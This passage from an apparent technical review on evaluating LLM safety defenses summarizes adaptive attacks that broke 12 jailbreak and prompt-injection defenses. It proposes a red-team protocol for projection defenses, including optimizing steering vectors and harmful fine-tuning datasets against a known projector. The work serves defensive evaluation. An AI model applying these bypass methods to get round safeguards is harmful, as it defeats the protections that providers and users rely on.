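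### Twelve language-model defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that most developers of language-model defenses no longer ran strong adaptive tests, and instead used fixed lists of old attacks or ran a standard method such as GCG without adapting it. The team attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

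Their attacks repeatedly propose some text, score the defended model's response, keep the best attempts and change them. The team ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, but against only one defense, because the team considers gradient attacks on text unreliable. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. The third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

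The table shows the highest success rate that any automated attack achieved against each defense. For defenses that protect AI agents from prompt injection, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The fixed attack is a standard injection from the AgentDojo benchmark. A dash marks a defense that the team tested on other benchmarks.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
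|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions in it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful activations | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | – | 100% |
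| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects attacks with a classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects attacks with a classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects attacks with a proprietary filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | – | Over 80% |
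| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's, and it is about the same as without the defense.

MELON directly measures how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it.

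How badly the defenses failed varied by model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to overcome these defenses too, but they didn't test that. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defenses added few queries to the attack. The median successful search took 13 queries without a defense and 14 to 46 with one.

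In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Surviving automated prompt attacks is therefore a fairly weak test of a projection defense.

None of the 12 defenses in the study projects out a direction. Circuit breakers comes closest because it acts on activations. The study is relevant to projection mainly because it shows that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence that new ones will fail.

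### Measuring harm in text

Harm in free text is harder to define than an error by an image classifier. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make security research harder at every stage because researchers disagree about which answers are harmful, attackers may use any text, and no search method reliably finds the worst prompt. They recommend working on smaller, precisely defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding.

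They also discuss an opposing view that resisting jailbreaks may be simpler than resisting adversarial images, because a language model only needs to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context.

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list three problems with this. Judges are less accurate than people, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack that works on the model may also make the judge misclassify the answer. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can appear perfect because both miss the same harmful answers.

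Low scores are especially sensitive to judge error. Let t be the true share of harmful answers, b the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and a the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a rate of

o = bt + a(1 − t)

and the true rate is

t = (o − a)/(b − a)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 6% of all answers as harmful, which would be a good result for many of the defenses described earlier. The true rate of harmful answers is 5.6% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, but only 1.2% if it wrongly flags 5% of them. The judge's error rates can change when a defense changes the style of the answers, so people need to check a sample of answers from each version of the model.

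Fine-tuning can reduce a model's ability to answer questions, and a safety test can wrongly count this as a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B often answered the unsafe questions with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these letters as unsafe.

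The measured safety also depended on the choice of unsafe questions. After training on school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring safety at the training settings that give the best accuracy on the customer's task, instead of at arbitrary settings. They also recommend always reporting how coherent the answers are. For a projection defense, this prevents a misleading comparison in which the defended model is safe only because it has learned very little.

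### A protocol for projection

#### Reveal the projector

The defender should give the attacker the exact matrix U, the layers and token positions where the projection acts, and any threshold. If the method recomputes its directions, as SafeGrad does, the attacker should also get the code and safety examples needed to simulate the recomputation.

Russinovich tested CounterSteer against attackers with different levels of access, and other defenders could do the same. If an attacker who has the exact vector succeeds much more often than one who rebuilds it from the published method, the defense relies partly on keeping the vector secret.

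#### Optimise the harm itself

The attack should run with the projection switched on and aim for harmful answers. For someone who publishes a steering vector v, the problem is to maximise

H(Pv), where P = I − UUᵀ and ‖v‖ ≤ B

Here H measures how harmful the steered model's answers are, and B limits the length of the vector. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to v is P∇H, where ∇H is the gradient at the projected vector. Each step therefore stays in the orthogonal complement without a penalty term.

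The capped-cosine attack's objective was instead to increase v·r, where r is the refusal direction. With the projection on, the corresponding quantity is (Pv)·r, which is zero for every v, so it can't distinguish a harmless vector from one that works through other directions. This makes the objective inconsistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

This is also one of the precisely defined problems that Rando and colleagues ask for, with continuous inputs, a limit on length and an exact gradient. If the defense failed here, that would be a serious warning, even though an attacker who can only send prompts might not be able to produce the same activations.

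When the attacker is a fine-tuning customer, each attempt has to include proposing a dataset, simulating the provider's training and projection, and scoring the finished model. If the defense has a threshold, the tester should also attack a version that projects every time, so that the threshold doesn't hide how much the projection itself contributes.

#### Vary the rank, the layer and the side

A result for one projector may depend on a lucky choice of projector. The tester should therefore vary the rank, which is the number of directions removed, and run a new attack at each rank, because an attack optimised against a defense that removes one direction may not suit a defense that removes eight. A graph of attack success and model usefulness against rank then shows whether any rank stops the attack without making the model much less useful.

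The tester should also compare projecting at one layer with projecting at several, since later layers can rebuild what an earlier projection removed. For weight updates, output-side and input-side projections have different gaps, so a result for one is little evidence about the other.

#### Compare with random projectors

A projection may help only because it weakens the update. The usual control removes the same number of random directions, but that control can be too easy to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions contain on average only 0.05% of a vector's squared length. The two directions that Lee and colleagues removed from the ordinary attack contained about 60% of its squared length.

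A second control should therefore shrink the whole update by as much as the projection does. If the projection removes a share e of the update's squared length, the control multiplies the update by √(1 − e), which is 0.63 for e = 0.6. A third control can remove random directions within the update's span.

The tester should compare the chosen projector with many random ones. If it were no better than a random projector, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first against 19 of them.

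The attack also needs a control. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model. For projection, the tester could find two directions that each cause a behaviour, remove only one, and check that the attack finds the other. If it can't, its failure against a real defense is not good evidence that the behaviour can't be produced another way.

#### Report the costs and the errors

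The defender should report how much of the customer's improvement remains, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and how many mistakes the judge made on a hand-checked sample.

A test should also report attack success for different amounts of search by the attacker, because any one figure would be misleading without the others. In the SEAM experiment, refusal removal succeeded on 4% of requests with one random setting, on 58% with the setting that worked best on a separate set of prompts, and on 73% when the attacker could try all 96 settings on each request.

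Small tests can't support strong claims. None of Russinovich's 12 attacks with a rebuilt vector succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. Even a low success rate matters if attackers can retry. If each attempt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, 40 attempts give a 33% chance of at least one success.

#### Have outsiders attack

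Developers who have spent months on a defense may stop looking for weaknesses too early. JBShield's developers had reported complete success before another team found the attack that broke it. Developers can make outside testing much easier by releasing their code and trained models. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

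Outside tests are especially important for open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers rigorously test what their models do after someone removes the safeguards.

### Retesting Safe LoRA

In its mixed-data test, *Safe LoRA* combined 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples and projected seven matrices. This test is a good candidate for a retest, with several changes to fit the protocol.

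The attacker would know the alignment matrix C and the threshold τ but could still choose only the 1,100 examples. They could simulate the training and projection on a public copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat and keep the dataset that caused the most harm after projection. The tester would repeat the attack with several seeds and thresholds.

Three controls would be just as informative. The first would delete the updates to those seven matrices completely, and the second would shrink them as much as C does. If either gave the same safety and summarisation scores as the defense, the direction of the projection would not explain the result. The third would keep the strengths in C but assign them to random directions.

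Lee and colleagues' adaptive attacks erased the advantage that a similar projection had over shrinking. But their strongest attack changed how the model was trained, so nobody has yet shown whether a customer who controls only the data could erase it too.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments show why the protocol tests usefulness. They trained models on harmless data with ordinary LoRA and with Safe LoRA. For Safe LoRA, they reported the most accurate and the safest versions across several training settings.

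| Model and method | Task accuracy | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training on arithmetic | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| LoRA | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| Qwen-3-8B, before training on science | 23.73% | 6.80% |
| LoRA | 77.73% | 5.71% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 75.93% | 9.74% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 67.80% | 6.57% |

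On Llama, the most accurate version of Safe LoRA kept 97% of the improvement in arithmetic and more than halved the rate of harmful answers. The safest version reduced harm only slightly further and kept just 17% of the improvement, yet it would look best in a paper that reported only the rate of harmful answers. On Qwen, both versions were less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful answers. Because the results differed this much between models even without an attacker, a retest would need to cover several models before measuring how much an informed attacker gains.

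### What a surviving defense may claim

No set of failed attacks can prove that a defense is secure. Qi and colleagues suggest the ratings for safes as a model for security claims. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

A provider could make a similar claim about a projection defense. For example, it might say that a customer who knows the projector, controls 1,100 training examples and tests 200 datasets can make the model answer at most 10% of harmful requests, compared with 45% without the projection. The provider should also name the models and tasks the claim covers and state how much the projection reduces the model's usefulness. It could make a narrower claim if it only wants to protect customers who include harmful examples by accident. A defense that reliably protects them is useful even if a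 determined attacker can beat it.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a defense makes attacks slower or more expensive. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't count a defense as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Attacks on small models are cheap. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one study cost about $200, so a defense that made the attack ten times as expensive would raise the price to only $2,000.

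When a defense makes attacks harder, its value depends on how often the attacker has to repeat the extra work. A harmful adapter only has to be made once, and everyone who downloads it benefits. But someone who sends prompts to a hosted model may have to search again for each request, and the provider can limit their queries or close their account. Making that attacker use 100 times as many queries could stop most attacks in practice, even if a successful prompt always exists.
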